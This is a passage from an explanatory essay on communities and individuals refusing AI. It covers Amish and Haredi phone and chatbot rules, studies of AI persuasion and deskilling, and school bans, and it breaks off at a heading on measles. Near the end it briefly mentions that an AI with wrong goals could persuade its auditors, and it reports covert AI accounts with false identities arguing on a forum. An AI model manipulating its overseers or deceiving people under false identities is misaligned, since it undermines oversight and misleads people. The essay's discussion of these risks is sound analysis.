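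Amish builders began using cell phones in the early 1990s because new housing developments often had no landlines yet. Once those phones could reach the internet, they brought it into homes where the churches had already forbidden it. In one Indiana settlement, roughly 100 construction crews left each day and needed to make calls, but several ministers wanted members to give up cell phones, which they feared would lead to affairs by text message and to pornography. The settlement responded with the "black-box phone", a desk telephone that connects to the cellular network through an attachment and gets its power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Ems saw one during her fieldwork (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*).

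The black-box phone lets a builder use a telephone without owning one or bringing one home. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. It can't send texts or reach the internet. It is bulky and needs a vehicle for power, so it is unlikely to end up in anyone's bedroom. Similarly, most Amish will ride in a car but not own one. They are strictest about technology in schools and homes, where children are growing up. They allow more in a barn or workshop, and more still on a distant building site.

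These compromises can also reverse a change. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had accepted a wireless home phone with no texting or internet, and the members who had cell phones got rid of them. The wireless phone and the disconnections of 1910 show that the Amish are not simply adopting technology slowly, because a district can withdraw something its members already find useful.

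Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who spent decades studying the Amish, called such arrangements bargains with modern life. He argued that the Amish resist new technology but negotiate when they must, because a group that only resisted would become a relic. Ems puts more weight on individual members, who keep devising workarounds and arguing about them. She met many people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it. One was Noah, a minister who had a smartphone and a Facebook account and believed that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems thinks such members are adapting tools to their work while staying in conversation with their church, and she doesn't consider them hypocrites.

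Some Amish communities don't strictly enforce their technology rules. In Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, David Weaver-Zercher, a historian of American religion, compares Amish people who hide their smartphones to a son who shows respect for his father's rules by breaking them only when his father isn't looking. He also describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but seldom stop business owners from using them. This arrangement avoids conflict, but it also means nobody knows how many members still follow the rules.

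### Growth without influence

The Amish have been very successful by one measure, population growth. In June 2026 there were about 421,200 Amish in North America, in 3,285 districts, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Their population had grown by 32% since 2017 and doubles about every 20 years. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church.

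If an Amish couple has five children and 85% of them stay Amish, the next generation has more than four members for every two in the last. Even if only two in five stayed, the community would roughly hold its size. So AI would have to drive away a very large share of young people before the community began to shrink.

But this growth does not show that the Amish influence anyone else, and few outsiders join them. They are about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, and their refusal to own cars has not stopped their neighbors from driving or changed what carmakers build. They have protected their way of life without constraining the technology, and even their survival depends partly on legal tolerance from the wider society. Retention also does not measure obedience, because someone who joins the church and secretly keeps a phone still counts as retained.

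### ChatGPT in Holmes County

Holmes County, Ohio, has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. In May 2026 the journalist Erik German described how one extended family there, the Wengerds, uses AI. Their church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and internet access through a religious filter, according to *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), QOSHE's reproduction of the story's opening.

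They use AI mostly for business. The Amish men whom German met use it to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication business, as saying that with only a fax machine and voicemail "I'd have to shut my doors". Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor that wanted to buy an excavating machine. He had no computer at hand, so he researched it by calling ChatGPT's phone number on his flip phone, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*.

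Going by German's account, Lewis broke no rule. His church had banned one device, and he used the chatbot through another that the church allows. A district may have approved flip phones years ago because they could do so little. The phones have barely changed, but a caller can now use one to ask a chatbot for almost any kind of advice.

The Amish habit of keeping technology at work rather than at home still seems to help. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens and manages property, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he has no access to one at home. But the separation isn't complete. Daniel Wengerd, a minister in the church, used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine to his wife, Mary Ellen, who suspected it because the note was too eloquent. This is a harmless example of second-hand exposure, since the AI's writing reached her at home on paper.

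Few of their neighbors have tried generative AI. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried it. In a settlement of about 40,000, that comes to fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5%. This is one expert's guess, and it covers only people who are online, so it could miss those who use AI only by phone.

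Other districts are far stricter than the Wengerds'. In upstate New York, members of the Swartzentruber Amish, one of the most conservative groups, won't speak into a telephone and ask non-Amish neighbors to make calls for them. But around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones had been fairly common for a decade by 2015. The Swartzentruber telephone rule, which is much older than chatbots, therefore also protects families from talking chatbots. A Shipshewana family would need a new rule to get the same protection.

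### From banning the internet to filtering it

Among Haredi Jews, rabbis set the rules and members don't vote on them. Many Haredim belong to Hasidic groups, each led by a rebbe. Others follow the heads of yeshivas, schools where men study religious texts well into adulthood.

In May 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, the New York Mets' baseball stadium, to hear rabbis warn them about the internet. Ayala Fader, who wrote a book on technology in Haredi life, says the rabbis first wanted a total ban but soon realized it was impossible. They settled on filtering, and an industry grew up to supply "kosher" devices. Keene writes in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that some kosher phones have a filter and others have no web browser. Many families also keep no television.

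In a 2023 letter, more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidic movement, based in New Square, New York, banned AI "in any shape and form, even by phone". JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence* reports that the letter specifically mentioned OpenAI. The Chabad-Lubavitch movement, also Hasidic, has embraced technology.

The "even by phone" clause became more important later. On January 4, 2026, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey, after learning that people could talk to AI on an ordinary telephone or text it from a kosher phone. They planned a communal fast, followed by a ban on AI texting or a campaign for phones that block it. Some Haredim mocked the plan online, and Keene, reporting soon after the meeting, was unsure whether the fast would take place.

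The rabbis' objections to AI went beyond indecent content. One rabbi at the meeting said that people who get used to a machine that agrees with them won't be able to handle friction in a marriage. Another leader objected to getting a commentary for the Sabbath meal at the push of a button. Haredim regard the effort of studying Torah as holy in itself, so for them a tool that removes that effort defeats much of the purpose of studying.

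The Gur letter that followed in February called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and more dangerous than an unfiltered internet, according to Israel National News. Its ban on conversation also covers automated customer service that uses AI. This will be harder to obey than avoiding chatbots, because a Gur family doesn't control whether a person or an AI answers when it calls the bank. Reaching a person will also get harder as more companies automate their phone lines.

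The Satmar Rebbe went further in an emergency address to his movement's institutions around the world, telling his followers to stay away from every device that gives access to AI, including kosher phones, Israel National News reports. He said that families had kept out earlier dangers, such as computers and videos, by not bringing the devices home, but that "this time there is no such solution", since any phone in the house could reach AI. He also said that anyone who knows of a person with a connection to AI must report it to that person's institution.

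### Bright lines and conditions

By contrast, Israel National News reports that the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim's committee on media lets adults use AI to get specific information they need, but not for entertainment. The committee tells them to keep their use brief and check the answers. Nobody may ask AI for rulings on religious law, partly because it may invent its sources. Teenagers may not use AI themselves, even with a parent beside them. If they need something from it, their parents ask and pass on what they approve. Young women who have finished seminary may use it for professional or academic study under their parents' supervision.

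| Community | Main rule | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Skver (2023) | No AI of any kind, even by phone | No exceptions reported |
| Gur (2026) | No conversation with AI, even for work | Supervised tools that only produce an output |
| Satmar (2026) | No device that can reach AI; report people who use it | No exceptions reported |
| Karlin-Stolin | No independent use by teenagers; no religious rulings | Specific, necessary uses by adults |
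| The Wengerds' Amish church | No smartphones or social media | Flip phones and filtered internet, including AI |

The Gur rule is easier to apply because a person has either talked to AI or not. It also targets the conversation itself, so it still works when AI moves to a new device. But an accountant who can't use a chatbot at work may lose clients to one who can, and members who can't afford to obey the rule may start to ignore it.

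Karlin-Stolin's rules burden members less, and more people could probably live with them. But they rely on each adult to judge honestly what is necessary when nobody else sees the screen. A member can begin with a question about an invoice and go on to ask about a quarrel at home without deciding to break a rule. The rules are firmer for teenagers, because their access goes through someone else. They still receive some of AI's answers after their parents have reviewed them.

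### The computers in Bnei Brak

In April 2026 the Israeli news organization Shomrim published a test of how well one filter works, done at a computer center in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv. The center serves residents who have no computer at home. Its machines use the strictest level of Haredi filtering, which used to allow only email and government websites. The company that supplies the filter says it now also filters conversations on some AI sites.

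Shomrim's reporters asked an AI model on one of these computers the kinds of questions a troubled member might ask. The filter interfered at first, but within minutes the model was discussing subjects the filter was meant to block. When the reporters wrote as a yeshiva student attracted to men, it warned about the dangers of conversion therapy and explained how to reach support groups. It also described theologies without a supreme being. When they wrote as a student who felt he should join the army, which most Haredi rabbis oppose, it encouraged him to enlist.

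A single failure shows that the filter can fail even at its strictest setting, but not how often filters fail. The reporters tested one center and one company's product, and gave no count of the questions the filter stopped. They were also trying to get answers, while many users at the center just want to send an email. A filter that fails after a few minutes of trying may still stop someone who is idly curious. The reporters' invented users already had doubts, so the test doesn't show what AI would tell a contented member who asked about something else.

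Spiriton's interviews for the same report suggest that the filters fail for the more ordinary reason that they get in the way of work. David, a 32-year-old from a strict community, said that some of his friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for their jobs. He said that one of the community's main rabbis had recently told a meeting that they could no longer talk of banning the internet, and that the head of the yeshiva then distinguished using it to earn a living from using it to shop. David also said that almost everyone he knows consults ChatGPT.

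Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who strongly opposes AI, told Spiriton that two of his daughters use it in their jobs, in graphic design and accounting. He worries most about authority. A rabbi who is asked about religious law gives a ruling, he said, but AI lists every opinion and lets people choose the easiest. He expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, because people will trust it more. That trust may or may not worsen their judgment, but a community whose members obey rabbis has good reason to fear even an accurate rival adviser.

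Three interviews and one computer are better evidence of what Haredi members and rabbis argue about than of how many Haredim use AI, which they can't establish. Their evidence on the pressure of work is consistent with what the Amish businessmen told German.

### What holds a boundary

Members keep a rule most reliably when they agree with its purpose. Sam, an Amish businessman whom Ems interviewed, said that his community must teach young people "the why" of its rules. A Haredi man who believes that study should be hard has his own reason to avoid chatbots, even without a filter. Secular campaigns seldom have this advantage. Most of QuitGPT's supporters, for example, could switch to a rival chatbot without going against their beliefs.

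Rules are also easier to enforce when other people can see violations. Weaver-Zercher points out that an Amish man who buys a car can't hide it for long, but he can easily hide a smartphone. The black-box phone works partly because it makes phone use public again. Flip phones used to do something similar, because carrying one showed that a person was following the rule. But people can now talk to AI on a flip phone, and an observer can't tell that apart from a call to a supplier.

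Visibility matters only if breaking the rule has consequences. Amish members risk discipline and shunning, but where ministers leave business owners alone, there may be almost no penalty for having an office computer. The Satmar duty to report is meant to make breaking the rules riskier where parents can't see it happen. It could work in the short run, but it may also teach people to trust their friends less and hide their phones better.

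Suppliers can help enforce a community's rules. In Israel, a committee of rabbis runs a telephone authority that can block numbers on kosher lines. Israel National News reports that the United States has no equivalent, which is why the telephone chatbots alarmed the Lakewood rabbis so much. The Amish and their religious relatives, the Old Order Mennonites, sometimes make their own equipment. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite in Lancaster County, sells a computer that has word processing, spreadsheets, accounting and design software but no internet, games or music. He told The Inquirer that he sells about 400 a year (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*).

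Hoover can do this because he controls the whole machine and refuses to add to it. Filter companies have less control because they restrict AI that another company builds and keeps changing. A community could instead run a small model on its own computers, with only the material it approves, but Hoover's experience suggests it would have trouble keeping the system that limited. Some communities banned his machines as too close to ordinary computers. More often, he said, customers grew dissatisfied because he wouldn't let them install other programs, so they built their own systems and "eventually drifted into the internet world".

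### What wears it down

Earning a living puts the most pressure on these rules, and religious leaders can't simply tell people to accept less money. Hoover explained that Amish and Mennonite families want their own small businesses so they don't have to spend all day in large factories among outsiders. If refusing AI ruins those businesses, members may have to take jobs that expose them to much more of the outside world. Haredi communities face a similar choice. Online selling suits them because women can do it from home, and Keene found that Haredi leaders already expect AI to become unavoidable in that trade. So rabbis and ministers make an exception for work, but members can then get to the forbidden uses by asking the same machine a different question.

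AI that people can reach by telephone removes another defense. Earlier rules worked by keeping out a device, such as a television or a smartphone, but even strict communities have decided they can't do without telephones. They can block the numbers of known AI services, though someone has to keep finding new ones, or they can give up telephones, which almost nobody proposes.

Private use of AI may do the most damage in the long run, because Amish decisions depend on people seeing what a technology does to their neighbors. In 2014 an Amish businessman warned young people in Lancaster County that an internet phone is dangerous because it makes their choices private. He said individuals need the wisdom of others to make consistently good choices. If no one knows who is talking to a chatbot or what about, the district has nothing to discuss before communion. AI also changes so quickly that, after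 a trial of several years, members may reach agreement about a system that has already been replaced.

A community that can't agree about a technology may split. In 1927 a Pennsylvania Mennonite congregation divided after its bishop accepted the automobile and half the members refused the communion wine he offered. The dissenters kept their buggies. Penn State University Press, which published a history of their group, says it grew from 50 people to about 16,000 in some eighty years. Hoover expects the Amish in Lancaster County to have "a big split" over smartphones. Weaver-Zercher predicts that the strictest groups will reject computers and smartphones entirely, while others will accept them to varying degrees, though less than their non-Amish neighbors do. The psychologist Charles Jantzi is more pessimistic and has asked whether social media could be a "fatal error" for Amish culture.

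The outcome for AI seems likely to fall between these views. The strictest groups can probably keep out most direct use because they have already given up so many other technologies. Larger and more commercial communities will probably end up with rules about when and why members may use AI, and will find it hard to tell whether members follow them.

### When the ban is the harm

A breach of these rules is not always a failure of protection. Malki, a 21-year-old from Ramat Gan in Israel, told Spiriton that she grew up in a very closed Hasidic community and had been thinking of leaving it. She had learned to see everyone outside as monstrous, so she didn't dare contact even the organizations that help people leave. Then her parents tried to marry her off quickly. She began asking AI about everyday matters and moved on to work, relationships and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She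 left about a year before the interview and says she can't imagine having done it without AI.

A working filter would have cut Malki off from the only adviser she felt able to approach. Her story is one person's account, chosen by a journalist, but the circumstances that made AI useful to her are common in closed communities. Someone whose family, school and rabbi all give the same answer has nobody to ask for a different one. If that person is being abused, is gay, or wants an education that the community withholds, a chatbot may be where they first learn that outside help exists. It may also give bad advice, and a trained counselor would be safer, but Malki did not contact the organizations that could have provided a counselor until a year after she left.

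These rules burden some members more than others. In 2022, two large rallies urged Hasidic women to delete their social media profiles and give up their smartphones, and critics said this limited the women's income and access to information. Children have even less say, and Amish children receive little formal schooling. Baptized Amish adults at least chose to join and can vote on the Ordnung. Malki had no vote on the rules she grew up under. If she had been Satmar, anyone who learned about her conversations would now have a duty to report her.

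Her case also makes the Amish retention figures harder to interpret. A community that keeps 85% of its children has clearly given many of them a life they value. But the 85% also includes people who stay because they would lose their families if they left, or because they don't know how they would manage outside.

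## Whether refusing AI advice protects judgment

Rabbis who ban chatbots mainly want to protect their followers' faith. Other refusers want to protect their own judgment, which AI advice could damage in four ways. A chatbot might persuade people of something false. People might lose skills they stop practicing. They might depend on a system that later breaks down or becomes too expensive. And if most people take advice from the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at once.

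### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Their views moved by 9.4 points on average across versions of the experiment, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with one model, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

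The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it personal details about the participant added less than half a point. But the most persuasive versions were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

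A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who spent about eight hours on paid preparation and earned bonuses for success. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters had not closed the gap, but AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed. Participants could hardly tell whether their partner's claims were accurate. After five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a single conversation probably does little lasting damage. Talking to a chatbot about politics every week could have a much larger effect.

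People who refuse to talk to AI can't be persuaded in those conversations. But neither set of experiments included a group of people who had never used AI. In the 2026 experiments, even the control group chatted with AI about something other than politics, and all the participants were online volunteers. So the results don't show whether lifelong non-users would be harder to persuade if AI reached them some other way. They might be more suspicious of AI than regular users, or less practiced at spotting its mistakes. Refusal also keeps out good arguments along with bad ones, and it leaves people open to human persuaders such as the debaters, who moved opinions by 8.3 points.

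### Lost skills and dependence

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to help spot these growths. The AI ran only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

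The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, the patients in the second period were slightly younger, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A newer trial in Norway, by contrast, found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had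 AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final results were no different from their first. The trial could have missed a moderate loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a true final rate from about 23% to 31%. It also had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. It is therefore plausible but unproven that doctors lose skill by using AI.

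Randomized experiments give stronger evidence of cause, though over minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems and gave some of those people a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, and skipped almost twice as many. But the researchers had dropped more of the weakest people from the group without AI, which exaggerated the gap. A second experiment corrected this and found a smaller gap, 71% with prior AI help and 77% without, which is probably closer to the truth.

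The comparison group in these experiments worked without AI, but its members may have used chatbots at home for years. The experiments are a good test of short-term dependence because they show what happens when people lose an assistant they have just been using, but they do not test whether lifelong non-users stay better at fractions. People whose assistant never fails may not notice that they do worse without it. A chatbot outage does not directly affect people who refuse to use chatbots, but it might disrupt their bank or hospital.

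### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose nine doctors each answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority will be wrong about 2% of the time, because five or more doctors will rarely be wrong on the same question. Now suppose all nine follow an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. Each doctor gives better advice than before, but the majority is wrong five times as often, because all nine are wrong whenever the AI is.

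Real doctors share textbooks and teachers, so their errors were never fully independent. A patient who sees only one doctor is better off if that doctor follows the AI. The danger of shared errors is greatest where society relies on many separate opinions, as in juries, elections and scientific review.

There is little direct evidence of such shared errors so far, but there is evidence that one model can influence many people in the same way. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 824,634 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT overused. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers in unscripted science and technology podcasts said "delve" about 44% more often than the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. Its use later fell below the expected level, perhaps because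 people had learned to associate the word with AI. People would find it harder to notice a mistaken assumption about a drug that they had all picked up than an overused word.

### The cost of refusing good advice

People who refuse AI advice also miss the good advice, which may be plentiful in medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

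Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that specialists or teams would normally handle the 304 hard cases. The emergency cases are probably the fairer comparison. Even there, the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). But if only a third of the 33-point gap carried over to real hospitals, a doctor who refused AI would miss about 11 more diagnoses in every hundred such cases.

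In colonoscopy it is possible to set the benefit against the possible loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose this figure is right and the whole 6-point fall in Poland was also due to AI. If a clinic uses AI in a share *a* of its examinations, its average detection rate changes by

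8.1*a* − 6.0(1 − *a*) percentage points.

The clinic benefits overall if it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. Pedersen and colleagues note that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. If AI adds only 3 points, the threshold rises to two thirds. So fear of losing skill is a good reason to refuse AI that is often unavailable, but not AI that almost always works.

In education, students may lose much less by refusing AI. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version of the tutor designed to support students' own work partly reduced the harm. They also cite a 2025 study by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI performed worse afterwards.

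A student who refuses such help while practicing may therefore give up quick answers without learning any less. A student who is stuck and has nobody else to ask probably loses more by refusing.

### Second-hand exposure

People who refuse AI advice still take advice from people who use AI. Suppose a woman listens equally to ten people, and 30% of the advice each one gives comes from AI. Then about 30% of the advice she hears comes from AI, even if she has never used a chatbot. If she instead used to get half her advice directly from a chatbot and the rest from these ten people, quitting reduced AI's share from 65% to 30%.

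A person who refuses AI can avoid more of its advice in a community of refusers than alone. If six of her ten advisers are fellow refusers who get only 10% of their advice from AI, the AI share of the advice she receives falls to 18%. To lower it much further, she would have to stop listening to outsiders, including her doctor.

The 30% is only an illustration, but people were already using AI for private messages by early 2025. In a survey for *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7% of participants had used generative AI for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. AI can also influence the words people write themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that writers wrote about two more words of their own on a topic for every AI suggestion they saw on it.

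People also encounter AI through strangers online. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes social media accounts that consist largely of AI-made health messages, which people see without looking for medical advice. In another case, researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a live discussion forum. The accounts used false identities and argued with members, who had no chance to refuse. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the experiment had finished by the time members and moderators objected.

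In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a person who never talks to AI but reads its posts may avoid only a third of the persuasion.

The best measurement of how AI's influence passes from person to person comes from Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They paid 1,155 people to find the most rewarding path through a network of points. The best strategy, which people rarely think of, was to accept losses early to reach large rewards later. The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned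 the best strategy. All later players were human, and each saw candidates' scores before choosing a player from the previous generation to copy.

In nine of the 15 groups that began with machines, human players used the machines' strategy in every later generation. Nobody in the last generation of these 15 groups had seen a machine play, but everyone had learned through a chain of players that began with a machine. In 14 of the 15 groups without machines, nobody ever found the strategy.

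So people can learn from AI without using it, and in this experiment they benefited. The strategy spread because it worked and people could see that from the scores. In ordinary life, people often can't see whose advice was better, and the experiment didn't test how far a machine's mistakes would spread under those conditions.

### Non-users as an independent check

Refusers might help society even when refusal does little for them. They could notice mistakes that AI users have come to share. Researchers could compare them with users to learn how AI affects people. They could also keep skills alive in case AI fails or people decide to stop trusting it. This is a good argument, but it depends on four conditions that are hard to meet.

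Non-users can serve as a reserve of people able to take over from AI only if enough of them have the right skills. Pew found that American non-users are disproportionately old, so many will soon retire and their working knowledge will leave the workforce. The Amish preserve much knowledge of farming and carpentry, but few of them could take over from a hospital's AI. A useful reserve would include working radiologists, engineers and accountants who could do their jobs without AI.

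Second-hand exposure to AI makes non-users less independent, and so a less reliable comparison group. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that language models can change how people behave even when they aren't using one, because they expect others to use AI or have picked up habits from it. Non-users also differ from users to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had the chatbot but chose not to use it went on to solve 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Those who chose not to use it may have been more determined, so their score can't be credited to refusal.

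Skills fade without practice, whether or not AI is the reason. A doctor who refuses AI but sees few patients won't stay good at diagnosis, and if patients prefer doctors who use AI, those who refuse it may see fewer and fewer patients.

Finally, a reviewer's independent judgment helps only if somebody acts on the reviewer's objections. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a human reviewer who works independently is wrong on 20%. The reviewer will correctly disagree with the AI in 8% of cases and wrongly disagree in 18%. A manager who investigates every disagreement can catch four fifths of the AI's mistakes, but will find that the AI was right in about seven out of ten disagreements. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, about 96% of the reviewer's objections will be mistaken. Most managers would stop listening, even though the reviewer still catches four fifths of the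 AI's remaining mistakes.

That check is most worthwhile where a single mistake could be disastrous. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could use persuasion to influence its auditors. An auditor who reaches a conclusion before talking to the system, and who reports to someone other than its developer, would be harder to mislead. The auditor could still use AI in the rest of life.

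### Rules short of refusal

Refusing AI advice protects judgment mostly because people keep practicing and thinking independently, and they can still do some of both while using AI. The table compares several rules based on the evidence so far.

| Rule | Direct persuasion | Lost skill and dependence | Shared mistakes | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take no AI advice | Prevents it | Prevents them if people keep practicing | Reduces them | Lost, except second-hand |
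| Decide first, then ask AI | Little effect | Probably reduces them | Leaves a record of separate answers | Kept |
| Ask for hints, not answers | Little effect | Probably reduces them | Little effect | Partly kept |
| Work without AI on some days | Little effect | Uncertain | Little effect | Mostly kept |
| Learn a skill before using AI for it | Little effect | Probably reduces them | Little effect | Delayed |

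Deciding before consulting AI is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they accept an answer. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying such techniques as a remedy for lost skill. A radiologist, for example, could record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Deciding first gives weaker protection from persuasion. Participants in both sets of persuasion experiments recorded their opinions before they talked to AI, and many still changed them.

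The evidence for asking a chatbot for hints instead of answers comes from Liu and colleagues' second experiment. People who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for hints may not work as well for someone who has to be told to do it.

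The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI. But the Polish doctors already had such practice. In the months after AI arrived, they did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice was not enough to prevent the decline.

Some evidence also counts against training without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. Six doctors are far too few to settle the matter, but a good AI may show beginners growths they would otherwise never learn to see.

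People can also learn to resist AI's arguments. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which participants played the part of a language model in training. The exercise made AI less persuasive, but participants did not reject everything it told them. Some libraries teach refusal as one option among several. McElroy (2026), in *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs*, describes workshops on opting out of AI, including one in Bangor, Maine, that drew 70 people. She argues that even a temporary break can help people decide which uses they want.

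### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts chose something close to a blanket refusal of AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that New York City banned pupils' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all pupils. Both districts were responding to parents' worries about technology in schools.

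The districts can block chatbots on their own devices, but AI is also part of many other products. Google puts an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with these summaries, but that doesn't help a child who has already read one. Design programs such as Canva use AI to suggest layouts, and the websites pupils use may contain unlabeled AI text. Strict Haredi filters have similar trouble with AI inside permitted services, and public schools have far less control over what children do at home.

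Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that a ban in practice probably means turning off chatbots and tools that write a pupil's essay or solve a math problem. That would be a sensible limit, because direct answers seem to do the most harm to later performance. A stricter reading of the ban could seriously disadvantage some pupils, because translation tools for children learning English and programs that read text aloud now often use generative AI too.

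Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group that favors caution about AI in schools, called it "a lazy argument" to say that nobody should try a ban because AI is everywhere. She is right that an imperfect ban can still do some good. If it stops most pupils from using a chatbot to do their homework during the school day, they will get more practice, even if they see a few search summaries. Clancy also hopes that bans will push companies to remove the worst features from their products, and two districts of this size buy enough to have some leverage.

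Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, would rather leave such decisions to schools or communities than to a whole district. Her approach could also produce better evidence. If New York had let a random half of its middle schools keep an AI tutor that gives hints but not answers, it could have compared their pupils' unaided test results with those of pupils under the full ban.

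## How refusal can leave communities exposed

A school district that regrets banning AI can lift the ban, but other refusals cause harm before anyone can reverse them. Researchers can measure such harm best for vaccine refusal, because they can count both the people who refuse and the illnesses that follow.

### The threshold for measles

How far measles spreads depends on *R*<sub>0</sub>, the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles it is between 12 and 18. If a share *p* of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects *R*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) other people. Outbreaks die out when that number is below one, which happens when

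*p* > 1 − 1/*R*<sub>0</sub>.

This herd immunity threshold is about 92% if *R*<sub>0</sub> is 12 and 94% if *R*<sub>0</sub> is 18. Two doses of vaccine prevent a little over 97% of infections, so the share of people vaccinated must be slightly higher than the threshold, and health agencies usually aim for 95%.

But people who refuse vaccines don't mix evenly with everyone else. Suppose *R*<sub>0</sub> is 15 and 95% of a county's 10,000 residents are immune. With even mixing, each case infects 0.75 others and an outbreak soon ends. If the 500 people without immunity all live in one town of 1,000 whose residents mostly meet each other, a case there infects about 7.5 people at first, even though 95% of the county is still immune.

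In *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks*, Kuylen, Willem and colleagues (2020) simulated measles in a population of 600,000 based on Flanders, in Belgium. They kept immunity at each age roughly constant and varied how often people without immunity shared a home. More clustering made outbreaks more likely, larger and longer. *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles in populations* notes that countries can have outbreaks even when more than 95% of people have had at least one vaccine dose, and clustering helps explain why.

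### Gaines County

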